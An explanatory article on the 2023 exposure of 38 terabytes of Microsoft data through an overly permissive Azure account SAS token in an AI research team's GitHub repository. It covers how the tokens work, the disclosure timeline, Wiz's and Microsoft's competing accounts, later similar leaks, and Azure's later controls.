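# The 2023 exposure of 38 terabytes of Microsoft data through an AI research team's storage link

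## How a link to AI models opened a whole storage account

In June 2023, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that a download link from Microsoft's AI research division gave access to an entire internal storage account, not just the AI models the division wanted to share. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of other data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The fullest source on how this happened is Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, published on 18 September 2023. Microsoft (2023) published its own report the same day.

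### The repository and its models

Wiz's team was scanning the internet for misconfigured cloud storage when it found robust-models-transfer, a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The repository belonged to Microsoft's AI researchers and offered code and models for image recognition. It accompanied *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Microsoft Research and MIT on transfer learning, which means training a model on a large general collection of pictures and then adapting it to a narrower task. People use transfer learning when they have too little data or computing power to train a model from scratch.

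The paper compared ordinary models with adversarially robust ones as starting points. A robust model's answers stay stable when someone changes a picture very slightly. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning* gives the example of an ordinary model, which can mistake a pig for an airliner after a change that no human would notice. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error on the training pictures, while robust training lowers its error on the worst version of each picture within a chosen distance, ε, of the original. Each value of ε therefore produces a different model.

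The robust models were less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet, the image collection used to train all the models, but they usually did better when adapted to other tasks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the robust model reached 95.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 81.3% when the team retrained only the last layer. When the team retrained the whole network, the robust model reached 98.7% and the ordinary one 97.7%.

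Anyone who wanted to check these results, or to start a project from a robust model, needed the trained models. Training them again took a lot of computing power. Salman and colleagues did not have enough to train their widest network at every value of ε that they tried on the others. The files were also large. The user hadisalman later uploaded 69 files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the one shown in *robust-imagenet-models / resnet50_l2_eps0.ckpt* takes up 205 megabytes. The researchers kept the models in Microsoft's cloud and told readers of the repository to download them from a web address there.

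### Storage accounts, containers and keys

Azure Storage is the part of Microsoft's cloud that holds files. A customer's top-level store is called a storage account. It holds containers, which work much like folders, and the containers hold the files, which Microsoft calls blobs.

Azure creates two secret account keys for every new account, each 512 bits long, according to Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys*. Either key gives full access to all the data in the account. (There are two so that an administrator can replace one while programs go on using the other.)

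Azure lets an owner share a file without handing out a key to everything by using a shared access signature (SAS) token, a piece of signed text added to the end of a web address. Anyone who has that address can use the data without a password or a Microsoft login, within the limits written into the token. The researchers used an account SAS, which can give access to everything in a storage account. Wiz describes it as the most popular kind.

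### Making an account SAS

The job takes a few clicks in Azure's web portal. The user sets the limits, and the rest happens in the user's own browser:

1. The user picks the scope, the permitted operations and the expiry date.
2. The browser downloads the account key from Azure.
3. The browser writes the choices into a short text, one to a line and in a fixed order. The order in Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* is account name, permissions, services, resource types, start time, expiry time, permitted internet addresses, protocol and version, with a line for encryption in newer versions.
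4. The browser computes a signature from this text and the account key.
5. The browser joins the choices and the signature into a single string, which is the token.

The fourth step is this calculation:

```
signature = Base64( HMAC-SHA256( account key, text ) )
```

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that takes a secret key and a text and returns a 256-bit number, and Base64 writes that number in ordinary characters. Without the key, nobody can feasibly work out the number for a given text. Any change to the text, even to one digit of the expiry date, gives a completely different number. When a request arrives, Azure rebuilds the text from the link, repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. If the signatures match and the request falls within the stated limits, Azure serves the data.

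Azure keeps no list of account SAS tokens. Wiz notes that creating one does not register as an event in Azure and that the token is not an Azure object. *Delete and ReSAStore*, from the security company WithSecure, likewise reports that a user who has the key can create a token offline, that this leaves no log entry, and that no command lists existing tokens. Owners therefore find tokens hard to track and cancel.

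### Reading a token field by field

Here is a token for an invented account, with a placeholder where the signature would be:

```
sv=2022-11-02&ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rwdlac&se=2045-01-01T00:00:00Z&spr=https&sig=PLACEHOLDER
```

And here is an invented token for a single file. Microsoft's *Use shared access signatures to delegate access to Azure Storage* has a token of this narrower sort as its teaching example, also valid for eight hours:

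```
sv=2022-11-02&sr=b&sp=r&st=2030-03-01T09:00:00Z&se=2030-03-01T17:00:00Z&spr=https&sig=PLACEHOLDER
```

In both, `sv` gives the version of the storage service and `spr=https` requires an encrypted connection. The other fields make the difference.

| Field | Full-control link to the account | Read-only link to one file |
|---|---|---|
| Services | `ss=b`: all of the account's blob storage | No such field |
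| Resource types | `srt=sco`: account-wide functions (`s`), containers (`c`) and files (`o`) | `sr=b`: one blob |
| Permissions | `sp=rwdlac`: read, write, delete, list, add, create | `sp=r`: read |
| Expiry | `se=2045-01-01`: the start of 2045 | `se=2030-03-01T17:00:00Z`: eight hours after the start |
| Signature | Covers the account's name and the fields, but no file name | Covers the fields and the path to the file |

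An account SAS has no field for the name of a container or file, so a user can make it read-only or set it to expire soon, but cannot limit it to one folder of models. Even if the researchers had made the token read-only, anyone who had the link and knew the file names could still have read the backups.

Using a broad token takes little skill. Because the signature does not cover a path, the holder can copy the token from one address and add it to the end of another in the same account. With the letters `s` and `l`, the holder can list all the containers, as Wiz's report does for Microsoft's account. With `c` and `l`, the holder can list the files in each container, and with `o` and `r`, download them. The permissions `w` and `d` let the holder overwrite and delete files, including the models that visitors were downloading. Wiz found that the leaked token gave this kind of "full control"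 over the whole account, and judged it essentially equivalent to having the account key.

A token's fields are unencrypted text, so anyone who knew the codes could have seen from the published link how much access it gave.

### Two narrower kinds of token

Azure also had tokens with tighter limits. A service SAS is signed with the account key, like an account SAS, but it covers only one storage service and usually only one container or file. It can also refer to a stored access policy, a rule kept on Azure's servers. The owner can alter or cancel the token later by changing or deleting that rule, an option an account SAS lacks, according to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*.

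To create a user delegation SAS, a user signs in, obtains a temporary key tied to their identity and signs the token with that key instead of the account key. The token cannot grant more than the user's own permissions, and the temporary key lasts at most seven days, as Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains. The token can give access to a container or a file but cannot be used to list the containers in an account. Microsoft's *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage Blobs* introduced the feature in September 2019 as a preview for non-production use, ten months before the link appeared on GitHub.

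The seven-day limit suits a quick exchange between colleagues better than a download page that has to work for years. A read-only service SAS on the container with the models would have suited that page better.

### Why the account looked private

Azure refuses anonymous requests unless the owner allows them. Each container has an access setting, which is "Private" by default for new containers, according to Microsoft's *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs*. Anyone who requests a file from a private container without credentials gets an error.

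The signature in a valid SAS token authorises a request, as the account key would, so the request is not anonymous. An administrator who checked the account in 2022 would have found settings that correctly showed no public access, even though anyone with the link from GitHub could download the contents. The stricter setting that bars anonymous access to the whole account would not have stopped these downloads either.

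Anonymous access sounds more dangerous than the link the researchers shared, but it would have done less harm here. If they had put the models in a separate container and allowed anonymous users to read it, strangers could have read the files there but not changed them or seen anything else in the account. Microsoft generally advises against anonymous access, but the objection is weaker for files that a team means to make public.

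### Almost three years in public

Wiz gives these dates. MSRC is the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that receives and investigates vulnerability reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | A SAS token first appears in the repository, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | The expiry date moves to 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the problem and reports it to MSRC |
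| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the token |
| 7 July 2023 | Microsoft replaces the token on GitHub |
| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft completes its internal investigation of the possible impact |
| 18 September 2023 | Wiz and Microsoft publish |

Microsoft (2023) gives the same dates for the report and the revocation, but no date for the original mistake. The July 2020 date is consistent with Microsoft's web page for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, which lists the code and models under 21 July 2020, one day after the token was added.

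Some press reports give the wrong date for the start of the exposure. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) puts the first commit on 5 October 2021, but in Wiz's timeline that is the day the first token was due to expire. Computer Weekly's *38TB Microsoft data leak highlights risks of oversharing* dates the sharing of the link to June 2023, the month Wiz found it. By Wiz's dates, a token was public for almost three years, with a possible gap of some hours in October 2021 between the first token's expiry and its replacement.

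The first token was valid for about fourteen and a half months, and its expiry was the only point at which the exposure could have ended by itself. The day after it was due to expire, the repository had a token valid for thirty years. Changing the date on an account SAS token invalidates its signature, so someone with access to the account key must have made a new token and put it in the repository. Neither company explains why the new token was set to expire in 2051. A plausible reason is that the download link for a published paper had just stopped working, and whoever fixed it wanted to keep that from happening again.

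The token's renewal also makes it unclear when the worst of the exposure began. Wiz describes the permissions of the token it found in 2023, which was valid until 2051, but its timeline doesn't give the permissions of the 2020 token, which may have been narrower. Wiz's evidence therefore supports full control of the account from 6 October 2021 to 24 June 2023, a little over twenty months. Before that, it shows only that a token was public.

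## What was exposed, by Wiz's account and by Microsoft's

Wiz and Microsoft agree on the basic facts of the exposure. Wiz focuses on what an outsider could have read and changed in the storage account, while Microsoft focuses on who, if anyone, was harmed.

### Wiz's account

The most sensitive material Wiz describes came from the workstation backups: passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys, and more than 30,000 messages from 359 Microsoft employees on Teams, the company's workplace chat program. Wiz published pictures of the list of containers, a small sample of the sensitive files, and a redacted Teams conversation.

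The 38 terabytes include everything the link gave access to except the models. Wiz does not say how much of this was backups, but two workstations would not normally fill that much space, so a good part of it was probably research data. Trend Micro, another security company, later described the contents as "employee backups and AI research artefacts".

Wiz considered the incident serious more because of the exposed passwords and the token's permissions than because of the volume of data. A password or key found in a backup might have given an attacker access to other Microsoft systems, and the token also gave full control over the public models. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, said that an attacker "would not need deep technical expertise" and that practically anyone could have found and exploited the data, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of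 data*. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder and chief technology officer, stressed that the write permission could have led to remote execution, meaning that an attacker could have run code on other people's computers, as Lemos reported in *Microsoft Azure Data Leak Exposes Dangers of File-Sharing Links* for the news site Dark Reading.

Both men were talking about what could have happened. Wiz does not allege that anyone else found the link or misused it.

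### Microsoft's account

Microsoft describes the data as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles, along with Teams messages between those two and their colleagues. It found that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk, and that customers did not need to do anything.

Microsoft was in a better position than Wiz to judge the consequences. Wiz could see that a file contained a password, but only Microsoft could check whether the password still worked, what it opened and whether anyone had used it. Companies normally close the accounts of employees who leave, so a former employee's backup may hold many passwords that no longer work. Microsoft also took time to investigate, finishing almost eight weeks after Wiz's report.

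Microsoft published its conclusion, though, without the findings behind it, and it left out several of the facts that make Wiz's account alarming.

| Point | Wiz | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 38 terabytes besides the models | No figure |
| Workstations | Disk backups from two employees | Backups of two former employees' profiles |
| Messages | Over 30,000, from 359 employees | Messages between the two and their colleagues; no number |
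| Passwords and keys | Passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys | Not mentioned |
| Power to change files | Full control, including deleting and overwriting | Calls the token "overly-permissive" without listing its permissions |
| Customer data | Not mentioned | None exposed |
| Other internal services | No finding | None at risk |

### Where the accounts conflict

Wiz's figure of 359 people and Microsoft's figure of two are compatible, because Wiz counted everyone whose messages appeared in the backups and Microsoft counted the owners of the workstations. Two people who use a chat program every day for a few years will easily collect messages from several hundred colleagues.

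Microsoft's closing summary is harder to defend because it describes the exposed information as "unique to two former Microsoft employees" and their workstations. That description does not cover messages written by hundreds of other people or any research data in the account. Microsoft worded its opening summary more carefully, saying only that the exposed data "included" the backups and messages.

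Microsoft said no customer data was exposed, and nothing in Wiz's report contradicts that. Employees sometimes discuss customers in chat, and Microsoft does not explain how it checked the messages or what it counted as customer data, but Wiz had access to the files and reported no customer records.

Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, but Microsoft concluded that the exposure put no other internal service at risk. Both can be true if the passwords had expired, or if the services also required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. But a password that was useless in June 2023 may have worked in 2021, when a token was already public. To rule out any risk, Microsoft would have to know when each backup entered the account and which of its passwords and keys worked from then on. Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly whether any of the passwords or keys still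 worked when Wiz reported the link, or whether it replaced them.

Microsoft's comments to the press added little on this point. A spokesperson repeated the assurance about customers and internal services in The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations*. *White Hat Hackers Discover Microsoft Leak of 38TB of Internal Data* (Crouse, 2023) reports that when the technology site TechRepublic asked Microsoft for comment, the company referred it to the published post.

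### Whether anyone else used the link

Microsoft's post does not address whether anyone besides Wiz had taken data. When TechTarget asked, a Microsoft spokesperson replied, "Our investigation did not identify any other unintended access."

How much this proves depends on Microsoft's records. Azure can log every request to a storage account, but Wiz says customers have to turn logging on separately for each account and pay for it. According to Trend Micro, these logs include the name of each file requested, the size of the response and the requester's internet address. With logs going back to July 2020, investigators could have distinguished a request for a workstation backup from ordinary model downloads.

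Without logs, investigators would have had much less evidence. By default, Azure keeps only aggregated figures on an account's activity, for up to 93 days, so on 22 June 2023 the figures would have gone back only to late March. They can show how many requests used a SAS token, but every legitimate download of a model from this account used one too. If a stranger had copied a few files from a backup in 2021, investigators could not have detected it from these figures two years later. Microsoft has not said whether logging was on, so its statement could be strong evidence that nobody else got in, or it could cover little more than the previous three months.

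Microsoft also has not said whether it compared the model files with clean copies to see if anyone had altered them. The repository, the obvious place for people who had downloaded the models to look for a notice, was no longer accessible when The Hacker News covered the disclosure in *Microsoft AI Researchers Accidentally Expose 38 Terabytes of Confidential Data*. In an undated Hugging Face post, *Link to code is broken*, the user BenjoCowley asked for another way to reach the code.

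### What each company had to gain

Wiz sells software that scans companies' cloud systems for mistakes like this one. Its report includes a section for customers on finding SAS tokens with Wiz's secret scanning (an automatic search for passwords, keys and tokens published by mistake), and the page ends with an offer of a product demonstration. Luttwak told The Record that cases like Microsoft's are "increasingly hard to monitor and avoid", and in his statement to Crouse he recommended that security teams gain more visibility into AI research, which is roughly what Wiz sells.

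Former Microsoft engineers founded Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft AI Researchers Expose 38TB of Data*, but the company now belongs to one of Microsoft's rivals. SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026) reports that Google, whose cloud business competes with Azure, completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz on 11 March 2026. The sale came two and a half years after the report on the storage account, so it can't explain what Wiz wrote in 2023. It is more relevant to Wiz's newer findings about Microsoft, such as a flaw in the Cosmos DB database service that Wiz announced in the summer of 2026. Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) carries both companies' statements about that flaw. As in 2023, Wiz described what an attacker could have done, and Microsoft replied that its investigations had found no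 evidence of harm to customers.

Microsoft, for its part, sells the storage service involved and had every reason to reassure the people who pay for it.

These interests probably affected what each company emphasised more than the facts it reported. Microsoft had almost three months to examine Wiz's findings before they were published. It confirmed the token, the backups and the messages, but neither confirmed nor disputed Wiz's numbers, so Wiz is the only source for the 38-terabyte volume and the count of 359 employees. The Record reports in its opening sentence that Microsoft confirmed the exposure of 38 terabytes, but the statements it quotes do not include that figure.

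### The warning that Microsoft dismissed

Microsoft blocked all outside access to the account within two days of Wiz reporting the link. The model downloads presumably failed for almost two weeks, until the repository got a new token. Luttwak said that Microsoft had moved quickly and that the incident "could have been worse", according to *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed big cache of data* (2023), a Bloomberg story published by Deccan Herald.

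Microsoft could have acted sooner, because its own scanning system had detected the link that Wiz reported, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive, meaning a harmless match. The system rescans the complete history of every public repository belonging to the company or its affiliates, looking for published secrets. Microsoft volunteered the error, which does not appear in Wiz's report, and said it had fixed the underlying fault. It did not give the date of the detection, which would show how much of the exposure a correct decision could have prevented. It also did not explain whether a person or a program dismissed the finding, or whether the same fault had hidden other links.

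Microsoft also changed a separate safeguard. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, automatically scans public code for secrets, free of charge. It reports some of them directly to the companies that issued them, according to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*. Microsoft supplies the detection that GitHub runs for SAS tokens.

Before the incident, this detection flagged links that led to sensitive content, such as private cryptographic keys and virtual machine disk images. The link in robust-models-transfer led to AI models, so it probably would not have been flagged. Microsoft widened the detection to cover any token that may have an excessive lifetime or permissions, whatever the link leads to. An expiry date in 2051 should now be enough to raise an alert.

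A broader rule also flags more harmless links, and staff who see many false alerts may dismiss a real one. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes work after this incident to reduce low-value alerts without missing real secrets.

### More tokens within weeks

Microsoft wrote on 18 September 2023 that its repaired system was now detecting and properly reporting "all over-provisioned SAS tokens" in its repositories. Ten days later, Nitesh Surana, a researcher at Trend Micro, reported a counterexample. The date comes from Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft PC Manager SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), an advisory from Trend Micro's programme for reporting flaws to software makers. The advisory rates the problem's severity at 10.0, the highest possible score.

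Surana's token was in winget-pkgs, a public Microsoft repository on GitHub that lists where a Windows installation tool can download programs. Anyone could use the token to list, read, overwrite and delete files in a storage container with releases of PC Manager, Microsoft's maintenance program for Windows. Trend Micro traced the first such token in the repository to November 2022.

The link that Trend Micro reproduces appears to be much newer. The installer's file name contains the digits 20230918, and the token was due to expire exactly 180 days after 18 September 2023. Someone therefore probably created the link on the day Microsoft published its assurance.

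There are at least two possible explanations. The link used the address pcmanager.officeplus.cn instead of Azure's usual one, so a scanner that looks for Azure's address would have missed it. Trend Micro advises searching for the token's fields for this reason. Alternatively, Microsoft's system may have flagged the token before anyone had time to remove it. In that case Microsoft's statement would have been literally true, even though the container was still open to strangers.

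Surana's team had gone looking for such tokens after reading Microsoft's account of the 38-terabyte exposure, according to the abstract of the talk *Tokens & Takeovers*. They found another behind the download button on PC Manager's official website. On 3 October Surana reported two more, which the initiative describes in *Microsoft Azure SQL Managed Instance Documentation SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment* (2024) and *Microsoft Azure US Accelarators Synapse SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment* (2023). These three are weaker evidence about Microsoft's scanning of GitHub, because a token on a website or in documentation may never have passed through a repository, but they make it hard to treat the AI researchers' link as one team's isolated mistake.

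According to Trend Micro, Microsoft has since told researchers that using a token or password they find to access other people's data breaks the rules of its Azure bounty programme. Researchers are supposed to report a suspicious token without testing it and let MSRC determine what it exposes. The rule protects the people whose files are in the account, but a researcher who found a similar link today and obeyed the rule would never learn what it exposed. The public would then depend on Microsoft for the kind of figures that came only from Wiz in 2023.

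## Was the sharing feature or its use to blame?

Wiz blames the exposure on account SAS tokens, which it considers unsafe for sharing files with outsiders. Microsoft blames the way its employee used one and says that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability.

### Wiz's case against account SAS

An account SAS has no practical limit on its lifetime. Wiz found no upper limit on the expiry date, and Trend Micro puts the maximum at 9,999 years. Wiz's scans showed that organisations often use tokens with very long lifetimes, so Microsoft's researchers were not alone in choosing a distant date.

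Azure keeps no list of SAS tokens, so an administrator can detect one only when someone uses it, and only if the paid logs are turned on. According to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*, the logs and metrics also use the same label for all three kinds of SAS token, so an administrator cannot tell from that label whether a request used a seven-day token or a thirty-year one.

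The same weaknesses help intruders, because someone who gets hold of an account key for an hour can make a long-lived token and keep access afterwards. Crouse quotes Microsoft's security blog of 7 September 2023, which warned that attackers may create a "high-privileged SAS token with long expiry". Eleven days later Microsoft wrote that the feature had no security issue. The two statements are compatible if "security issue" means a way around Azure's rules, since an intruder with the key is using the feature as Microsoft designed it, but Wiz's complaint is about that design.

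Wiz advises customers to guard an account SAS as closely as the account key and to avoid using one for external sharing. It recommends a service SAS with a stored access policy instead, or a user delegation SAS when the recipient needs the files only briefly. To stop staff from creating account SAS tokens, an organisation can remove their permission to read the account keys, then replace the keys to cancel existing tokens.

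### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft regards a SAS token as a secret that users have to create and handle properly, like any other secret. It points out that a token can be safer than an account key because the user can restrict it to particular files, operations, network addresses and times.

That is true of SAS tokens in general, but Microsoft's post does not distinguish between the three kinds. A reader could conclude that the researchers only needed to choose a narrower setting, when in fact they would have needed a different type of token.

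### Cancelling a leaked token

Microsoft and Wiz agree that the owner cancels an account SAS by replacing the key that signed it. Microsoft presents this as an assurance that the owner can revoke a token at any time. Wiz calls it "no easy task", because replacing the key also breaks every other token signed with it, along with any program that still uses the old key.

In 2012, Microsoft's own *Introducing Table SAS (Shared Access Signature), Queue SAS* warned that replacing the key was the only way to cancel a token that had no stored access policy, and that doing so would cancel other tokens still in use.

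Replacing the key works well enough in an emergency. Microsoft shut off the leaked token within two days of Wiz's report. It works less well when an administrator only suspects that an old token grants too much access. Azure has no list of tokens, so the administrator cannot know in advance what will stop working and has good reason to delay. Deleting the link from the repository is not enough, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of files. Microsoft's *Inside the attack chain* (2025) includes version histories among the places where attackers can find account keys and SAS tokens.

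### The limit Azure used to enforce

Microsoft advises customers to make every SAS token expire within an hour. Until 2012, Azure enforced that limit on tokens for blobs and containers, unless the token referred to a stored access policy, which is a server-side rule. The owner could therefore cancel any token that lasted more than an hour separately.

Microsoft originally limited a shared access signature (SAS) to one hour unless it referred to a stored access policy. It removed that limit in the storage version dated 12 February 2012 and recommended short lifetimes instead. In late 2015 it introduced the account SAS, which *Account SAS now supports all storage services* promoted as offering "parity" with the account keys. An account SAS cannot refer to a stored access policy, so the old limit would have applied to every one.

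This history supports Wiz. The thirty-year token was possible only because Microsoft's engineers had decided to let tokens without a server-side rule last indefinitely and to offer tokens that cover a whole account. Both options had legitimate uses. For example, an app that sends photos to a customer's storage may need to work for more than an hour without asking for a new token. But these decisions left users to provide a safeguard that Azure had once provided.

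### Microsoft's rules and a public download link

Microsoft's post ends with five rules for SAS tokens. They suit an app that fetches a customer's own files, but some of them make no sense for a link posted on a web page for anyone to use.

| Microsoft's rule | Applied to a public download link |
|---|---|
| Grant access to as few files as possible, with only the permissions needed | Possible with a read-only service SAS; impossible with an account SAS, which cannot single out a container |
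| Let the token expire within an hour and have users request a new one | Impossible for a fixed link in a repository |
| Treat the token as a secret | Impossible, since the link is for everyone |
| Have a plan for cancelling it | Possible with a service SAS and a stored access policy; with an account SAS, the plan is to replace the key |
| Monitor its use | Possible if the owner turns on logging |

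The researchers could have met the one-hour rule by running a small web service that gave each visitor a fresh link, but they would have had to maintain the service for years. Because it would have given a link to anyone who asked, it would have provided no more protection than a permanent read-only link to the models.

Microsoft can fairly reply that the first rule was the one that mattered. If the token had only let people read the models, it would have done little harm, even though it was long-lived and public. But nobody could follow that rule with an account SAS on an account that also held private files. For this use, following Microsoft's advice therefore means choosing something other than an account SAS, as Wiz also recommends.

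Microsoft's training material *Create shared access signatures* tells readers not to assume that a SAS token is always the right choice, and suggests making a container public when everything in it is meant for public reading.

### A separate account for public files

The safest arrangement would have been a separate storage account containing only the models. Microsoft's *Remediating anonymous read access for blob data* recommends moving files that need anonymous access to an account reserved for that purpose and forbidding anonymous access everywhere else. Wiz also recommends dedicated accounts for external sharing. Luttwak was stricter than his company's report. According to CybersecAsia, he advised people never to share files from a private account through a SAS token and to use a separate public account instead.

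Keeping public files in a separate storage account protects private files even if someone makes a mistake with the link. If the researchers had done this, a stranger with the same thirty-year, full-control token would have found no backups, but could still have overwritten the models. Anonymous read access would have prevented the overwriting.

The arrangement has its own weakness, because anyone who later saves a private file in a public container publishes it. A team has to remember what the account is for, but that is easier than remembering every link anyone has made to a private account.

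Azure's settings now make it slightly harder to share files through a public container, the safer choice, than through an account SAS token, the riskier one. In August 2023, Microsoft began turning off anonymous access by default for all new storage accounts. An owner who wants a public container now has to change one setting on the account and another on the container, but can create an account SAS without changing any settings. The new default prevents accidental exposure, but it may also lead people in a hurry to use a token for files that should be public.

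### Two leaks in Microsoft's own software distribution

Trend Micro's PC Manager cases complicate both companies' explanations. The token in winget-pkgs (ZDI-23-1527) and the one behind the website's download button (ZDI-23-1528) were service SAS tokens that each covered one container. Trend Micro measured the containers at 384 and 127 gigabytes and thought they held multiple releases of the program.

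Trend Micro reported no exposed private backups, so limiting the tokens to one container worked in that respect. But both tokens gave strangers full control of a container and were not due to expire until March 2024. Neither referred to a stored access policy, so Microsoft would have had to replace an account key to cancel them.

An attacker could have replaced PC Manager's installer with a malicious program. WinGet, an installation tool, offered some protection because the list it relies on, winget-pkgs, includes a fingerprint calculated from each installer's contents. WinGet warns the user if a download does not match, although Trend Micro thought some people would trust Microsoft's name and continue. Trend Micro considered the website the more dangerous route. Some releases of PC Manager also updated themselves automatically, so a malicious file might have reached computers that already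 had the program. The storage account held no signing certificates, so an attacker could not have used it to sign a fake installer in Microsoft's name. Trend Micro does not report that anyone tampered with the files.

Microsoft replaced the website's token with a read-only one, then sent visitors to its app store. It also removed the tokens from the WinGet list.

These cases weaken Wiz's claim that account SAS tokens were the root cause, because product teams also gave too much power to service SAS tokens, the narrower kind. Wiz recommends service SAS tokens only with a stored access policy, however, and these had none. The cases also make it harder for Microsoft to blame one careless researcher, since people in several parts of the company that built the feature made similar mistakes with it.

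Microsoft told Trend Micro that researchers should report a suspicious token without testing it, which is at least practical. Trend Micro recommends searching code for unexpired tokens whose permissions start with `rw`, which researchers can do without opening anyone's files.

### A later case outside Microsoft

In April 2025, Trend Micro's researchers told the software company Wondershare about an over-permissive SAS token in RepairIt, a program that repairs photos and videos with AI. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Wondershare Repairit SAS Token Incorrect Permission Assignment Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) announced the flaw that October, when no fix was available, and gave limiting use of the product as the only remedy. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for this flaw and 9.1 for a second flaw, in the permissions of a separate storage account token.

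Trend Micro's *AI-Powered App Exposes User Data, Creates Risk of Supply Chain Attacks* reports that an access ID and secret key built into the program RepairIt let anyone who extracted them read and change the files in its cloud storage. The storage held source code, AI models, installers for other products, and customers' photos and videos. Trend Micro advised developers to use separate storage for each purpose.

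RepairIt is weaker evidence against SAS than the severity scores suggest. The advisory gives little detail about what the SAS token gave access to, and the detailed description concerns an ID and key. If the developers put both kinds of credential into the program, each with too much access, a better SAS design would have fixed only part of the problem.

### What Azure has changed

Microsoft promised in its 2023 post to build its advice into the default settings for storage accounts. Since then it has added useful controls, but most help only people who choose to use them.

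| Change | Status | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No anonymous access to new accounts | Complete in all regions | Nothing |
| Blocking of SAS tokens that exceed a time limit | Generally available since July 2025 | Set a limit on the account and choose "Block" |
| User delegation SAS for tables, file shares and message queues | Generally available by April 2026 | Choose this type of token |
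| User delegation SAS that only a named user can use | Public preview since February 2026 | Choose it and name the user |
| User delegation SAS limited to one folder | Generally available since April 2026 | Choose it and specify the folder |

The time limit is the change most relevant to the 2051 token. Azure lets an owner set a SAS expiration policy, a maximum lifetime for tokens on that account. In November 2024, Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* stated that the policy "doesn't prevent" anyone from creating a token that lasts longer. Anyone who did so saw a warning, and Azure recorded the token's use if the owner had turned on logging.

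Microsoft then added an option to block requests made with long-lived tokens, although Azure still cannot stop someone from creating one on their own computer. Devicebase's *Live Resize for Premium SSD v2 and Ultra NVMe Disks*, which reproduces Azure's July 2025 announcements, includes the option's general release. Azure subtracts the token's start time from its expiry time and compares the result with the owner's limit. A token without a start time also fails, which may surprise users who followed Microsoft's training advice that they could leave it out.

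In the May 2026 version, Microsoft strongly recommends blocking, but logging is still the default. Blocking does not apply to a service SAS with a stored access policy. An owner who sets a one-hour limit and chooses "Block" therefore gets something close to the rule Azure enforced for everyone before 2012.

The three additions to user delegation SAS make a good type of token more useful. On Microsoft's storage blog, Microsoft employee ellievail (2026) announced that these tokens now work with Azure Tables, Azure Files and Azure Queues (*User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues*). *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) introduced a preview of tokens for named users. The recipient has to sign in with Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, so a leaked link is useless to a stranger. *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation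 SAS is now generally available* (despindola, 2026) illustrates folder-level access with a token that opens a company's sales reports but not an invoice stored one level up.

None of them suits a public download page, because the seven-day limit still applies and strangers cannot use a token made for a named person.

They also do not prevent anyone from making an account SAS. Azure accepts requests authorised with an account key unless the owner forbids them. StratoLens' *Azure Storage shared key auth* (July 2026) reported that this was still the default for every storage account, and Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China gave the same default in August 2026.

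### What would have stopped the thirty-year token

An existing control would have stopped the exposure. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* (2021) announced the general release of a setting that makes an account reject any request authorised with its keys, including requests that use account SAS and service SAS tokens. The announcement came on 7 May 2021, five months before someone at Microsoft extended the token's expiry to 2051.

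| Control | Available in October 2021? | Who had to act | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off key access | Yes | Someone who managed the account | Azure would have rejected it |
| Blocking long-lived tokens | No | Someone who managed the account | Azure would have rejected it, but accepted a full-control token within the time limit |
| A read-only service SAS for the models | Yes | Whoever made the link | The full-control token would not have existed |
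| A separate account for the models | Yes | The research team | It would have worked, but exposed only the models |
| A maximum lifetime for all account SAS tokens | No | Azure's engineers | Azure would have rejected it without any action by the researchers |

Turning off key access would have broken the download link, and a user delegation SAS could have restored it for at most a week at a time. For a lasting link, the researchers would probably have had to make a container public, which would have been safer. But they might instead have turned key access back on. According to Microsoft, the roles that let people change this setting also let them read the account keys, so a researcher who managed the account could have undone the protection to fix the link.

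A central security team can prevent this with Azure Policy, a tool for enforcing settings across many accounts. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* recommends it because changing each account by hand is "error-prone and difficult to maintain". Wiz similarly complained about having to manage SAS separately for each account.

If Microsoft turned off key access for everyone, some Azure services and many customers' programs that still depend on the keys would lose access to their data. But when it turned off anonymous access by default, it did so only for new accounts. It could do the same with key access, or set a generous maximum lifetime for new account SAS tokens. Either change would protect teams that start now, though it would not have helped the researchers if Microsoft had made it after they created their account.

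The researchers made a serious mistake, and Azure worked as designed, as Microsoft says. But Wiz is right that the design made the mistake easy to make and hard to notice. On a new storage account with default settings, a user can still create an account SAS that grants full control for thirty years, and Azure will accept it.

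## What the case shows about sharing AI data and models

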